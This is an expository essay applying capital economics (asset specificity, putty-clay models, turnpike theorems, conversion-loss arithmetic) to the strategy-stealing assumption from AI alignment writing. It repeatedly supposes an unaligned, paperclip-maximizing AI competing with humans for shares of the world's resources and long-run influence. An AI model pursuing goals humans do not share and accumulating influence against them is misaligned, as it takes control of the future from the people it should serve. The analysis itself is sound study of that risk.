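# Asset specificity and putty-clay capital: how far wealth built by AI systems can later serve other ends

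## What it means for accumulated capital to stay flexible

Firms build most capital goods (factories, power plants, computers, software) for a particular use, and some of these goods are worth far less in any other. In putty-clay models of growth, an investor can choose any design for a machine before building it but cannot change the design afterwards. In transaction-cost economics, which deals with the costs of making and enforcing agreements between firms, asset specificity means that an asset is worth much more to one customer, at one site or for one purpose than it would be otherwise. Both ideas bear on a plan that AI researchers have discussed since at least 2019, in which people let AI systems accumulate wealth for them now and decide later what to use it for.

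Suppose an AI system works for a group of people who have not decided what they want in the long run. It earns money, builds factories and power plants, and uses them to build more. Some decades later, the people decide. The plan has worked if the capital can then serve the purposes they have chosen. If much of it can only make what it already makes, its cost overstates what it is worth to them.

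In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) imagined a world in which unaligned AI (AI with goals that humans do not share) controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. He asked whether humans could then expect to keep 99% of the long-run future. He credits Jessica Taylor with an argument that they could. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI does. This argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that wins them about as much flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that was open to the opponent.

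Christiano calls influence "flexible" if "humans can decide later what to do with that influence". He wants this property because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Rohin Shah, summarizing the post in a comment, glossed the term as "influence useful for many goals", which is slightly different because it concerns the range of choices rather than the timing of the decision. An owner may be free to decide late but able to afford only a few of the choices.

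Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default, mainly because an aligned AI can gather most resources just as an unaligned one would, but hold them for different people. He then lists eleven ways it could fail. The first, which he thinks is the most important, is that alignment fails. People who can build clever AI systems but cannot direct them to human purposes cannot use them to gather flexible influence. Other entries concern values that drift from one generation to the next, institutions that further their own agendas, and humans' need to stay alive and sane, which an AI interested only in paperclips does not share. In a comment, Lukas Finnveden grouped most of the list under three headings: some goals make influence easier to gather, such as those that are easy to check or coordinate around; the contest is not zero-sum, so a party may gain by threatening to destroy value;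 and humans care about things besides long-term influence.

None of the eleven concerns capital that is hard to convert. The closest objection is in a comment by Wei Dai, a persistent critic of Christiano's proposals, under the label "Different resources for different goals". An unaligned AI might use up resources that humans would have wanted in order to get resources that suit its own goal. If an aligned AI copies this strategy, people may work out their goals too late to save the resources they need. Wei Dai set the objection aside in the same comment because Christiano had described an interim arrangement that people would replace before reaching most of the universe's resources, say within 1,000 years. That is a good answer for resources that nobody has touched yet, but it does not cover the factories and power plants already standing when people decide on their goals.

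Capital that is hard to convert matters to the strategy-stealing assumption only to the extent that it hurts undecided people more than it hurts a rival with a fixed goal. A paperclip-maximizing AI would also have a growth phase, in which it builds mines, power plants and machine tools mainly to produce more capital, and it too would have to convert them when that phase ended. Its advantage is that it knows its goal from the start. Wherever two designs serve growth about equally well, it can pick the one that will later suit paperclip production, while people who have not chosen their goals have no basis for such a choice.

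### Terms for fixed and reshapable capital

Redeployment means moving installed capital from the use its builder intended to another use, as when a bakery's van starts carrying parcels.

Asset specificity is the degree to which an asset is worth more in its present use or relationship than in the next best one. Snyder (2024), in *Asset Specificity*, gives the example of an iPhone's connector plug, which differs from the plugs of Android phones, and measures specificity by the value lost when the asset shifts to its next best use. Plasticity, a related term from Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward, is the range of uses to which an owner may put an asset, as Peter Klein (2007) explains in *Plasticity and Asset Specificity*. An asset with many possible uses can still lose most of its value when its use changes. An old shipping container can become a shed, a market stall or a site office and be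 worth little as any of them, while a taxi has few other uses but may sell as a family car for nearly its full value. Shah's gloss on flexible influence is about range, but how much people can do with their wealth after a change of mind depends at least as much on how much value it loses.

Two ratios measure that loss. The recovery rate is the price an asset sells for in another use, as a share of its replacement cost net of depreciation. Suppose a pizzeria closes and a school kitchen buys its oven for 1,800 to bake bread. A new oven would cost 10,000, and wear has taken 4,000 off that, so the recovery rate is 1,800 out of 6,000, or 30%. The conversion loss is the share of an asset's value lost in redeployment, including the cost of conversion. If it takes 40,000 of building work to turn a shop worth 200,000 into a flat worth 180,000, the loss is 60,000 out of 200,000, or 30%.

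Malleable capital, or putty-putty capital, can change its form at any time and at no cost. Economists assume capital of this kind in simple growth models. Putty-clay capital can take any form before it is installed but is fixed afterward, just as cloth can become any garment until a tailor cuts it into a jacket. In putty-clay models, economists track each vintage, meaning all the capital installed in one period with that period's technology. Few real assets fit either description exactly. A tailor can make a waistcoat out of a jacket with some waste, and for real assets the practical question is how much value is lost in converting them to another use.

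### Owner, user and end

Selling a power station changes its owner but leaves its turbines, site and customers as they were. Christiano's picture of money going into a different bank account describes this kind of change, which raises legal and political difficulties but no engineering ones.

A change of user can greatly reduce what a machine earns, even if it goes on doing the same work. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate this with a printing press. A publisher pays the owner $5,500 a day for the press. Running it costs $1,500, which leaves $4,000, just enough to cover the daily share of what the owner spent on it. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 for the same service on the same site, leaving $2,000. Moved elsewhere, the press would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day after running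 costs. The $3,000 difference between serving the first publisher and moving the press is the quasi-rent, which is what an installed asset earns above the least that would keep it in its present use. Of this, $2,000 depends on keeping the first publisher rather than switching to the second, and the first publisher could try to bargain some of that away if it understood the owner's position.

Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, defines specific assets by this dependence, as assets with a significantly higher value inside a particular trading relationship than outside it. That definition suits the study of contracts, but it is less informative about a change of end, meaning a change in the purpose that the capital finally serves. The press in the example could print schoolbooks instead of newspapers for the same publisher, perhaps at no loss. A power station needs no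 modification to serve a new end when its electricity goes to hospitals instead of aluminium smelters. Capital with a widely useful output can therefore be tied to a site and a customer and still be flexible for people who are undecided about their goals. A plant whose only product is no longer wanted is inflexible in this sense, even though any number of firms might be able to run it.

These distinctions matter less to a single owner who can trade. Someone who owns a car plant and comes to care only about hospitals can sell the plant, at its value as a car plant, to a buyer who still wants to make cars, and spend the money on hospitals. She loses nothing from the plant's specificity because other people still want cars. But if AI systems had built most of the world's capital, and the people they built it for changed their minds in the same direction at about the same time, few buyers would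 remain at the old price, and someone would have to bear the cost of physically converting the capital. One investor's freedom to move money around is therefore weak evidence that a whole economy can change course.

### The stock already built and the flow of new investment

People with new goals can also leave the existing machines as they are and build different ones. This helps more when growth is faster. Suppose a stock of capital worth 100 loses 5% of its value each year to wear, while investment keeps the total growing at 3%. After one year the total is 103, of which 95 is old and 8 is new. The old capital falls below half of the total in the ninth year. If the total doubles every year instead, the old capital is only 47.5% of it after one year. So if growth is fast and continues after the goals change, even capital that nobody can convert soon becomes a small part of the total.

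Growth may not continue, since people who have decided what their wealth is for may want to spend it rather than enlarge it. If growth stops and new investment only replaces what wears out, half of the old stock is still there after 13 years. The existing machines must also make the new ones, and if they can make only more of their own kind, new investment is no more flexible than the existing stock. The industries that produce capital goods, including the machines that make more machines, therefore matter more to flexibility than their size alone would suggest.

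Wei Dai dropped his objection because he reasoned that most resources would arrive after people had chosen. That may be true over the distant future, but it leaves open how much people would lose, and how long they would wait, in the first years after choosing.

### Measuring the loss

A hypothetical new machine costs 100 to build. Over its life, it will yield a present value of 120 in its current use or 50 in its next best use. Converting it costs 10 upfront and leaves it idle for a year.

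Without the idle year, 40 would survive, which is the 50 the capital yields in its new use minus the 10 spent on conversion. The idle year delays the 50 by a year, and the loss from that delay depends on what other capital earns in the meantime. At a return of 5% a year, 50 received a year late is worth 47.6 now, so 37.6 survives. In a very fast growth phase, the return might be 50% a year, in which case the delayed 50 would be worth 33.3 and only 23.3 would survive.

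| Deductions | Value that survives | Loss against cost (100) | Loss against value in present use (120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower yield | 50 | 50% | 58% |
| Lower yield, conversion cost | 40 | 60% | 67% |
| The same, and a year idle at 5% | 37.6 | 62% | 69% |
| The same, and a year idle at 50% | 23.3 | 77% | 81% |

In the two right-hand columns, loss against cost shows how much of the original outlay people fail to get back, and loss against value in use shows how far they fall short of what the machine would have given them if their purpose had been the one it already served. The second figure also approximates the loss from deciding late, if people who knew their eventual purpose could have spent the same 100 on a machine worth 120 for it. That makes it the better measure for the strategy-stealing assumption, since a rival with a fixed goal knows its purpose in advance. The comparison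 of the last two rows matters particularly for AI-built wealth because a given delay loses more when capital grows faster. A conversion that takes a year loses much more in an economy that grows by half every year than in an ordinary one, where the loss is small.

Sale prices show the loss against cost more readily than the loss against value in use. A buyer who had to convert the machine, with returns at 5%, would pay at most 37.6 for it, a recovery rate of about 38%. The resulting 62% loss against cost understates the loss against value in use, because this machine was worth more in use than it cost. The loss against cost overstates the loss from moving the machine when its value in its present use has already fallen below cost. If demand for the product had fallen until the machine was worth only 70 in its present use, the same buyer would still pay up to 37.6. The loss against cost would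 still be 62%, but the move itself would lose 46% of the remaining 70. Nearly half of the shortfall against cost would have come from the fall in demand, before anyone tried to move the machine.

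## The case that growth keeps options open

A machine that loses most of its value when converted to another use may still have been worth building if it added enough to growth beforehand. People who favour growing first and choosing later can therefore accept that conversion is expensive. They can argue that nearly all long-run goals call for the same investments until late in the growth phase, and that a fast-growing economy soon replaces the value lost in conversion.

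### Gathering resources for undecided people

The strategy-stealing assumption is that an aligned AI can gather most resources just as an unaligned one would. Christiano's main reason for it does not depend on people knowing which resources they will want. In the comments under his post, he contrasted the instruction "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable" with the request to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An AI following the first instruction would be limited by its user's guess about what is profitable. The AI he has in mind would instead value resources using the same knowledge unaligned AIs would have about which ones will help. It could also consider how easily resources can be converted to other uses. If a general-purpose machine tool will be worth more after a change of plan than a press that makes only paperclips, the AI can pay more for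 the machine tool today.

This argument requires that some investments be useful for many different goals. Economists assume this in one-good growth models and have proved a version of it in models with many goods.

### Capital in one-good growth models

Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, described an economy with a single commodity. People consume part of the output and save a constant fraction, and the accumulated savings are the economy's capital. If s is the fraction saved and n is the growth rate of the workforce, then

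change in capital per worker = s × output per worker − n × capital per worker

In Solow's growth model, capital per worker rises when it is low, because saving adds capital faster than the workforce grows, and falls when it is high. With the usual kind of diminishing returns to capital, the economy approaches balanced growth from any starting point. Solow wanted an alternative to the Harrod-Domar model, in which capital and labour work only in fixed proportions, so that a slight mismatch between saving and population growth brings rising unemployment or prolonged inflation.

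This smooth adjustment requires that old machines can work with more or fewer people, as if their owners could rebuild them overnight. The model also has only one commodity, so it cannot represent any loss of capital or output when a society gives up cars for hospitals.

Trevor Swan, who published a similar model in the same year, was open about this. Joan Robinson, a critic of the theory, had asked in what units anyone could measure "capital". In an appendix to *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956), Swan replied with the deliberately absurd assumption that all capital consists of identical Meccano sets (toy construction kits) that never wear out and that people can take apart and reassemble "with negligible cost or delay". He called these assumptions a scarecrow. He thought economists should judge such a simplification by how well it preserves the main patterns in the economy's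 behaviour, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

By that standard, malleable capital may be an adequate assumption in a study of total output over many decades, since most machines wear out in that time anyway. Solow proposed a stricter test for what he called crucial assumptions, the ones to which a theory's conclusions are sensitive. He said these should be reasonably realistic. Malleability is crucial to any conclusion about redeployment, because assuming it means assuming that redeployment costs nothing. The Solow and Swan models therefore give no evidence that capital is easy to convert.

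Solow's and Swan's growth models help show what happens after an economy loses capital. Suppose that converting the economy's capital to other uses destroys 65% of it. In Swan's main example, output rises with the 0.4th power of capital, so output falls only to 66% of its old level, because all the workers remain. Capital per worker is now below its balanced level, and in Solow's equation it grows faster until the gap closes. But if AI systems do the work, the workforce is also capital. If conversion destroyed 65% of the AI systems along with 65% of everything else, output would fall to 35% of its old level, and there would be no intact workforce to speed the recovery.

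### The turnpike theorem

The turnpike theorem supports the growth view better, because it does not need malleable capital. It uses a growth model that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1937, with many goods and many production processes. Each process turns stocks of goods at the start of a period into other stocks at the end. A one-year-old loom counts as a different good from a new one, and a loom becomes a lathe only if some process turns looms into lathes. Von Neumann showed that one mix of stocks allows the fastest balanced growth, in which every good increases by the same factor each period. He also showed that there are prices at which the processes in use break even and no other process makes a profit.

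Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow took up this model in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958). They imagined a planner who wants as much as possible of a particular mix of goods at a distant date, and compared von Neumann's fastest-growing mix to a turnpike, or toll motorway. A driver with a long way to go should take the motorway even if it does not lead straight to the destination. Similarly, they argued, a planner with a distant target date should spend most of the time near the fastest-growing mix, whatever goods are wanted at the end. Their proof covered two sectors and was not quite complete. Radner (1973) proved a stronger result in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, which first appeared in 1961. The best path can be far from the turnpike for at most a fixed number of periods, however long the path is.

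The proof compares the best plan with a simple one. Suppose people want the final goods in fixed proportions, such as ten hospital beds to one scanner. Each complete set is a bundle. If all goods are valued at von Neumann's prices, scaled so that a bundle is worth 1, the number of bundles in a stock can never exceed the stock's value.

At these prices, no process can multiply the value of its inputs by more than a, the growth factor on the turnpike. Radner showed that value is multiplied by at most d × a, where d is less than 1, in any period when the mix differs noticeably from the turnpike's. A plan that starts with a stock worth V and spends m of its T periods away from the turnpike therefore ends with a value of at most dᵐ × aᵀ × V.

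In the simple plan, people discard whatever part of the initial stock does not fit the turnpike mix and let the rest grow in balance. If the remaining stock contains B bundles at the start, it contains aᵀ × B at the end. The best plan must do at least as well, so

aᵀ × B ≤ dᵐ × aᵀ × V

The factor aᵀ cancels, and the length of the plan disappears with it. What remains is a limit on the time away from the turnpike:

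m ≤ ln(V/B) / ln(1/d)

For example, if V is 100, B is 20 and each period away from the turnpike reduces value by at least 5% (d = 0.95), the best plan is away from it for at most 31 periods, whether the plan lasts 50 periods or 5,000.

The inequality limits how many of these periods there can be, but not when they occur. Typically some come at the beginning, while the economy moves from its inherited stocks to the turnpike mix, and the rest at the end, when it produces the goods people want. Fonseca, in *Optimal Growth*, illustrates the timing with a one-good model in which a planner must accumulate a required amount of capital by a set date. With little time, the planner heads there directly, but with more time the best path bends towards the one that would be best if there were no final date. The example doesn't show how the mix changes, because with only one good the planner can have too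 much or too little capital but not the wrong kind.

Planners with different goals should hold nearly the same stocks for most of a long growth phase, which is what matters for Christiano's argument. A planner who will want hospitals and one who will want paperclips both do best near the turnpike. A group that has not decided what it wants can join them there and lose little, provided it decides before the time comes to leave. An AI that built for paperclips from the start would grow more slowly than its rivals in every period it spent away from the turnpike. Leaving the turnpike still loses a share of final wealth, which depends on how easily the available processes turn growth goods into the goods people want, but that share stays the same however long the growth phase lasts.

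### What the theorem needs

One of the two conditions Radner names as most restrictive is that people's preferences about the final stock do not depend on its scale. If they prefer one mix of hospitals and parks to another, they must still prefer it when both mixes are doubled. This excludes people who want a certain number of hospitals and after that only parks.

The other condition is that no other direction of growth is as profitable as the turnpike at von Neumann's prices. If two mixes grow equally fast, a planner can hold either, or move between them, without losing value. The proof therefore assumes away the ties between designs that give a rival with a fixed goal its advantage.

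The theorem also treats consumption only as an input, with no value in itself. Economists later proved turnpike results for planners who value consumption throughout, but if those planners discount the future, the proofs generally require the discounting to be slight. People who want to live well during the growth phase and care much less about its distant end therefore have a weaker reason to stay near the turnpike.

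Von Neumann's model has no natural resources that people cannot produce, and it assumes that technology never changes. The second assumption is a serious limitation because AI-driven growth would probably involve rapid technical change. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) shows that when production possibilities vary over time, the range of prices that can go with efficient paths still shrinks towards zero under certain conditions. Planners with different destinations would then come to value goods in nearly the same way, even though the turnpike had moved. However, they would need to foresee the technology to follow a moving turnpike, which is harder than following a fixed one.

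The simple plan also requires the turnpike mix to contain at least some of every good that people finally want. Otherwise B is zero and the formula sets no limit. If the fastest-growing economy makes no hospital scanners, people must be able to get from the machines they have to scanners in a reasonable number of steps. Whether real industries allow this is an empirical question, and almost all work on turnpikes has been theoretical. One exception is the work of the economist Jinkichi Tsukui, who applied the theorem to data on Japanese industries in the 1960s.

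### How long growth takes to make up a conversion loss

If a conversion is expensive, people can recover its cost by continuing to grow. Suppose that wealth W falls to rW on conversion, so that r is the share that survives, and then grows at a continuous rate g. After t years it is rW × e^(gt). Setting this equal to W gives the delay:

t = ln(1/r) / g

If r is 0.35, a figure based on the recovery rates examined in a later section, the natural logarithm of 1/r is about 1.05. At 3% growth, the delay is 1.05/0.03, or 35 years. If the economy doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the delay is about a year and a half.

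| Share that survives | Delay at 3% growth | Delay at 30% a year | Delay if wealth doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35 years | 4 years | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 23 years | 2.6 years | 1 year |
| 80% | 7 years | 10 months | 4 months |

After this delay, people are back to the wealth they had before the conversion, but they still have less than they would have had without it. If growth stays at g, they will always reach each level of wealth t years later than they would have without the conversion.

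The formula treats conversion as instantaneous. If capital also stands idle for c years while people rebuild it, they fall behind by

ln(1/r) / g + c

Faster growth shortens only the part of the delay that comes from lost value. If capital sits idle for a year while it is converted, the delay rises from 35 to 36 years at 3% growth, and from 1.5 to 2.5 years in an economy that doubles yearly. At very high growth rates, conversion time can matter more than the value lost.

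The formula also takes g as given, but building more adaptable machines to raise r may slow growth in the meantime. A later section considers this tradeoff.

### Where the fast growth rates come from

No large economy has ever doubled every year, so the short delays rest on forecasts. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for growth about ten times faster than in today's advanced economies. They define explosive growth as a year in which gross world product exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%. At that rate, the delay for a surviving share of 35% is four years. Doubling every year means 100% annual growth, more than three times their threshold.

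They give three reasons why AI could have this effect. If AI can replace human workers, people can add to the workforce by investing, just as they add machines. Output can then pay for more AI workers and more research, which raise output further, and growth accelerates. In their model, this happens unless returns to capital and labour diminish quite strongly. If output varies with the βth power of these inputs, β must exceed about 0.68, given an existing estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find in the United States.

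Growth could also be fast without any technical progress, if AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000 at the prices of the time. They calculated that if AI software used that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, an economy that saved about 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year. Finally, they argued that a short burst of automation could greatly raise output. Such a burst might end before people converted their capital, and it would not help them make up the loss afterwards.

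Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth by 2100. They report that Tom Davidson, in 2021, gave explosive growth this century a 30% probability if AI becomes sufficiently advanced, and that Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that machine intelligence might raise growth from 4.3% a year to around 40%. These are judgements based on economic models, applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

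The same review lists reasons for doubt. Regulation could hold back AI, and land, energy and capital may be hard to accumulate quickly. Some essential tasks may be hard to automate, which would limit growth however productive the rest of the economy became. The cheap-worker model also lets savers turn output into AI workers or other capital in any proportion. It treats a shortage of chip factories only as a delay in investment, which the two researchers found would slow growth slightly. If machine makers cannot easily change what they produce, people could face both a low surviving share and slower growth to make up for it.

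### If growth ends first

How much a conversion loss matters also depends on why growth ends. If people end growth as soon as they have chosen their goals, and only 35% of their wealth survives conversion, the loss is permanent. Even if their economy kept doubling yearly for six months after the conversion, they would end up with only about half of their earlier wealth.

The outcome is different if growth ends because the economy has reached a physical limit, such as the available energy and materials. An economy that is 1.5 years behind then reaches the same final wealth 1.5 years later. This case fits Christiano's concern with the distant future, where a delay of a few years may not matter. However, it assumes that conversion wastes only replaceable resources. People can't recover fuel burned to run the wrong factories, or land that somebody else has claimed in the meantime.

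### Influence as a share of the total

A delay does more harm when groups compete. If influence over the future depends on a group's share of all resources, a group that loses wealth while its rival loses none ends up with a smaller share, and its share stays smaller for as long as both grow at the same rate afterwards. The delay formula is not reassuring here, because the rival also grows during the delay.

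Suppose humans have a share h and a rival AI has the rest. If only the humans convert, and a fraction r of their wealth survives, their new share is

hr / (hr + 1 − h)

With r at 0.35, the ratio of the humans' wealth to the rival's falls to 0.35 times what it was. A starting share of 99% becomes about 97%, but 50% becomes about 26%, and any starting share below about 74% becomes a minority. The loss is therefore minor in Christiano's example, where humans begin with 99%, and severe when the two sides start with equal wealth.

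Christiano allowed that unaligned AIs might gain a one-time advantage because they care more about the long term than people do, but he thought this would leave the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing unchanged. Wei Dai replied in the comments on Christiano's post that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. A one-off loss from converting capital to other uses has the same effect on shares, and how much value people lose depends mostly on how large their share was to begin with.

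But the rival also has to convert its capital. If both sides keep the same fraction of their capital's value, their shares do not change. Otherwise, the humans' odds are multiplied by the fraction they keep divided by the fraction the rival keeps.

| Human share before | Humans keep 35%, rival keeps 100% | Humans keep 35%, rival keeps 50% | Both keep 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
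| 75% | 51% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 26% | 41% | 50% |
| 10% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

The turnpike theorem gives a reason to expect only a modest difference over a long growth phase, because a rival that prepares for its goal too early grows more slowly. The rival can still start converting its capital at the best moment, while people who decide late must start late. When several designs are equally productive, it can also choose the one that best suits its goal.

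On the other hand, human goals may be closer to what a growing economy already makes. People will probably still want electricity, transport and medicine after they settle on their long-run goals, while an AI that cares only about paperclips has no lasting use for most of these. If people kept 35% of the value of their capital and the AI kept only 20%, the human share of the combined value would rise from 50% to about 64%.

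## The putty-clay case: a design fixed when capital is installed

In Solow's model, an existing factory can employ any number of workers, while in the Harrod-Domar model it can employ only a fixed number. Johansen (1959), in *Substitution versus Fixed Production Coefficients in the Theory of Economic Growth*, proposed a compromise. Investors can choose among many combinations of labour and capital when they expand production, but the proportions are fixed once a plant is built.

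If Johansen was right about real machines, people who change their plans can apply the change only to machines they haven't built yet. They have to wait for the old ones to wear out, become too expensive to run, or become a small share of a growing total. Putty-clay models can be used to calculate how long that takes.

### How economists developed the idea

Edmund Phelps named the idea in *Substitution, Fixed Proportions, Growth and Distribution* (1963), comparing capital to putty before investment and hardened clay afterwards. He worked out the case in which the choice before investment follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, the standard smooth relation between inputs and output. Bliss (1971), in *On Putty-Clay*, analysed balanced and efficient growth without using that formula. Bliss also stated that technical progress in these models consists entirely of ideas for building new machines, so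 inventing a better loom does not improve the looms already in the mill.

Because the design is permanent, an investor in putty-clay capital has to forecast wages decades ahead. A firm with malleable capital can respond to this year's wages and adjust again next year. In 1969, David Cass and Joseph Stiglitz examined how the choice of technique depends on what investors expect and how much people save.

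Interest in putty-clay models faded after the 1960s, partly because an economist using one has to keep track of every vintage still in existence. Simon Gilchrist and John C. Williams found a way around this in 2000, with a model of the whole economy that starts from individual decisions to build, run and replace machines. They assumed that machines of the same vintage differ randomly in productivity, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (Gilchrist and Williams, 2002, *Investment, Capacity, and Uncertainty*). Thousands of rigid machines then add up to a smooth relation between total labour and total output.

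Hendrik Houthakker had similarly found in the 1950s that, with a different distribution of productivity, machines with fixed proportions add up to exactly the Cobb-Douglas formula. So even if total output responds smoothly to total employment, the machines themselves may not be malleable.

### Choosing, running and scrapping a machine

Suppose that every machine needs exactly one worker, so that a more elaborate machine means more capital per worker. Before building it, an investor can choose any amount of capital k, and the machine's yearly output will be

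output = θ × k^α

Here θ is the level of technology when the capital is installed, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly output rises with capital. Gilchrist and Williams usually set α at 0.36, so doubling the capital raises output by about 28%.

After installation, θ and k stay the same for the rest of the machine's life. A second worker adds nothing, and without any worker the machine produces nothing. The only decision left to the owner is whether to run it. If the wage w is the only running cost, the owner runs the machine as long as

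θ × k^α ≥ w

The price of the machine is missing from this rule because the owner has already paid it. As better machines appear, they push up wages across the economy, while the output of an old machine stays where it was. When the wage overtakes that output, the owner scraps the machine, even if it still works perfectly. If the wage starts at w₀ and grows at a rate q, this happens after

life = ln(output / w₀) / q

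Investors anticipate this date when they choose k. They add capital until the last unit just pays for itself. Under this formula, k then equals α times the present value of the machine's lifetime output. They also keep building machines until competition removes any profit, so the other 1 − α of that value goes to wages. With α at 0.36, a machine with lifetime output worth 100 today costs 36, and the other 64 goes to its workers.

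For example, with an interest rate of 5%, wage growth of 2% and no breakdowns, the investors' two conditions imply a starting wage of about 48.5% of the machine's output. Wages catch up with output after 36 years. If the interest rate and wage growth were both ten times higher, the starting wage would be the same share of output, but the machine would last only 3.6 years.

Rapid technical progress can thus lead owners to scrap old machines, as well as leaving those machines outnumbered by new designs. It leads to scrapping only by making the old machines relatively expensive to run. If an economy instead grew by adding more copies of the same AI workers and machines, the cost of running an old machine would not have to rise, and its owner would have no reason to scrap it.

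### Small responses first, large ones later

If energy becomes twice as expensive, the owner of an existing machine can run it or switch it off but can't reduce the energy it uses per unit of output, while an investor planning the next machine can choose a design that uses less. Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks (2019), in *Short- and Long-Run Dynamics of Energy Demand*, show that the long-run fall in a firm's energy use must be at least as large as the short-run fall. They use Paul Samuelson's economic version of the LeChatelier principle, that a competitive firm responds to a price change at least as much when it faces fewer constraints.

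This difference helps explain why energy use within a country responds little to year-to-year price changes, while countries with different energy prices use very different amounts of energy. Kehoe and Atkeson's *Models of Energy Use* (1997; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999) compares two models that reproduce both facts.

In Robert Pindyck and Julio Rotemberg's model, capital is putty-putty, and firms pay adjustment costs when they change their capital stock. Capital and energy are strong complements in this model in both the short and long run, so firms that use less of one also want less of the other. In the putty-clay model, they are complements only in the short run, while firms are using the machines they already have. In the long run, firms can substitute capital for energy by choosing different machines.

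Kehoe and Atkeson then introduced a tax that doubles the price of energy in each model. Long-run output fell by 33% in the putty-putty model but by only 5.3% in the putty-clay model. Machines in the putty-clay model are rigid once installed, but the long-run loss depends on the designs available to new investors, who can choose ones that need little energy. Firms in the putty-putty model have no good way to use capital without energy, so expensive energy also makes much of their capital not worth having.

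Rigid machines can therefore cause a long delay without a large permanent loss. Both percentages come from simulated economies. The putty-clay model probably overstates the delay, since in the data the ratio of capital to energy moves faster after a price change than the model predicts, perhaps because owners modify some machines or replace them early.

### Germany and Japan after the war

A sudden loss of capital also does more harm when machines are rigid. With Swan's malleable capital, all the workers could share whatever remained. Extra workers can't be added to putty-clay machines, so people who lose their machines have nothing to work with until someone builds more.

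Gilchrist and Williams (2004), in *Transition Dynamics in Vintage Capital Models*, simulated the destruction of 20% of an economy's capital. With malleable capital, output fell by 7% at first, and employment rose slightly. With putty-clay capital, employment fell by 15% and output by 17%. The putty-clay falls were smaller than 20% because lower wages made it worthwhile to run some old machines that had been idle.

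The 20% figure is meant to approximate conditions in West Germany and Japan in the early 1950s. War damage and dismantling had reduced each country's capital by about 20% to 25%. Some 10 million people then moved to West Germany and 8 million returned to Japan, which left less capital for each worker.

Over the next two decades, both economies grew very quickly, but not as a standard growth model would predict. In that model, when capital is scarce and earns high returns, investment jumps immediately and then declines. Shares earned about 25% a year in Germany and 28% in Japan during the 1950s, compared with an average of 15% in six other rich countries. Yet business investment was only 14% of output in Germany and 19% in Japan that decade, and it rose to 17% and 26% in the 1960s. Capital per unit of output fell in both countries during the 1950s and rose afterwards. West German unemployment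 fell from more than 10% in 1950 to less than 2% in 1960.

Gilchrist and Williams argue that this pattern arose because firms first needed enough machines for everyone to work with. In their simulations, firms begin by building many machines with little capital in each, which economists call capital widening. Once most people have work, firms put more capital into each machine, which is called capital deepening.

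The loss of capital alone does not explain the history. To match it, Gilchrist and Williams also had to assume that both countries gained access to better technology, about three quarters of it within five years, and that firms could use it only by buying new machines. This combined simulation starts with employment 16% below trend, fairly close to the actual figure of about 20%. Capital per unit of output falls and then rises, as it did in both countries. But simulated investment returns to its long-run share of output by 1953, whereas Germany's took until 1955 and Japan's share was still climbing in the 1960s. Gilchrist and Williams also set the size of the technological gain to match Germany's catch-up with the United States, which makes the simulation's fit less impressive. The shape and timing of the recovery are a better test, and the model does reasonably well on both.

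A change of purpose that made a fifth of all machines useless would resemble the first simulation. Output of everything else could not rise quickly, because the idle workers would have no other machines to work with. This is a worst case, because an unwanted machine, unlike one destroyed by a bomb, may have some second use.

### How quickly new machines take over

Suppose that the capital stock grows at a continuous rate g and wears out at a rate δ. T years ago, the stock was exp(−gT) times its present size. Of the capital that existed then, a share exp(−δT) has survived. Old capital therefore makes up exp(−(g + δ)T) of the present stock, and the share that people have installed in the last T years is

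1 − exp(−(g + δ)T)

With growth of 3% and depreciation of 6%, the share is about 59% after ten years. If the stock doubles every year, g is about 0.69, and the share is 53% after one year and 90% after three.

In Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks's putty-clay model of energy demand, energy use after a carbon tax approaches its new long-run level exponentially at the same rate, g + δ. They calculate that developed countries take more than eight years to reach half of the long-run effect of the change in technology. They also built this mechanism into a larger model of the Polish economy, in which a carbon tax reduced GDP less when firms could choose more efficient technology.

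Suppose higher energy prices lead investors to choose new machines that use half as much energy per unit of output, and the economy grows 3% a year. After one year, only 9% of the capital stock is new, so average energy use per unit of output has fallen by about 4%. After ten years, it has fallen by 30%.

In an economy that doubles every year, the same adjustment would take little more than a year. Putty-clay capital is then a weak objection to growing first and choosing later, as long as growth continues after people choose.

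But growth will slow if people switch all new investment to hospitals and parks. The new capital will not help to build anything further, and only the old stock will go on producing capital goods. As that stock wears out, it makes fewer of them each year. On this assumption, the new share after T years is

(g + δ)T / (1 + (g + δ)T)

where g is the growth rate before the switch. For an economy that had been doubling yearly, this gives 69% after three years instead of 90%. It also assumes that machines built to make other machines can make hospital equipment equally well, which a later section examines.

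The next table compares these cases with one in which growth stops and investment only replaces what wears out. Depreciation is 6% in every column.

| Years after the change | 3% growth throughout | Doubling yearly throughout | Doubling yearly before, new capital builds nothing further | No growth after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 53% | 43% | 6% |
| 3 | 24% | 90% | 69% | 16% |
| 10 | 59% | over 99% | 88% | 45% |

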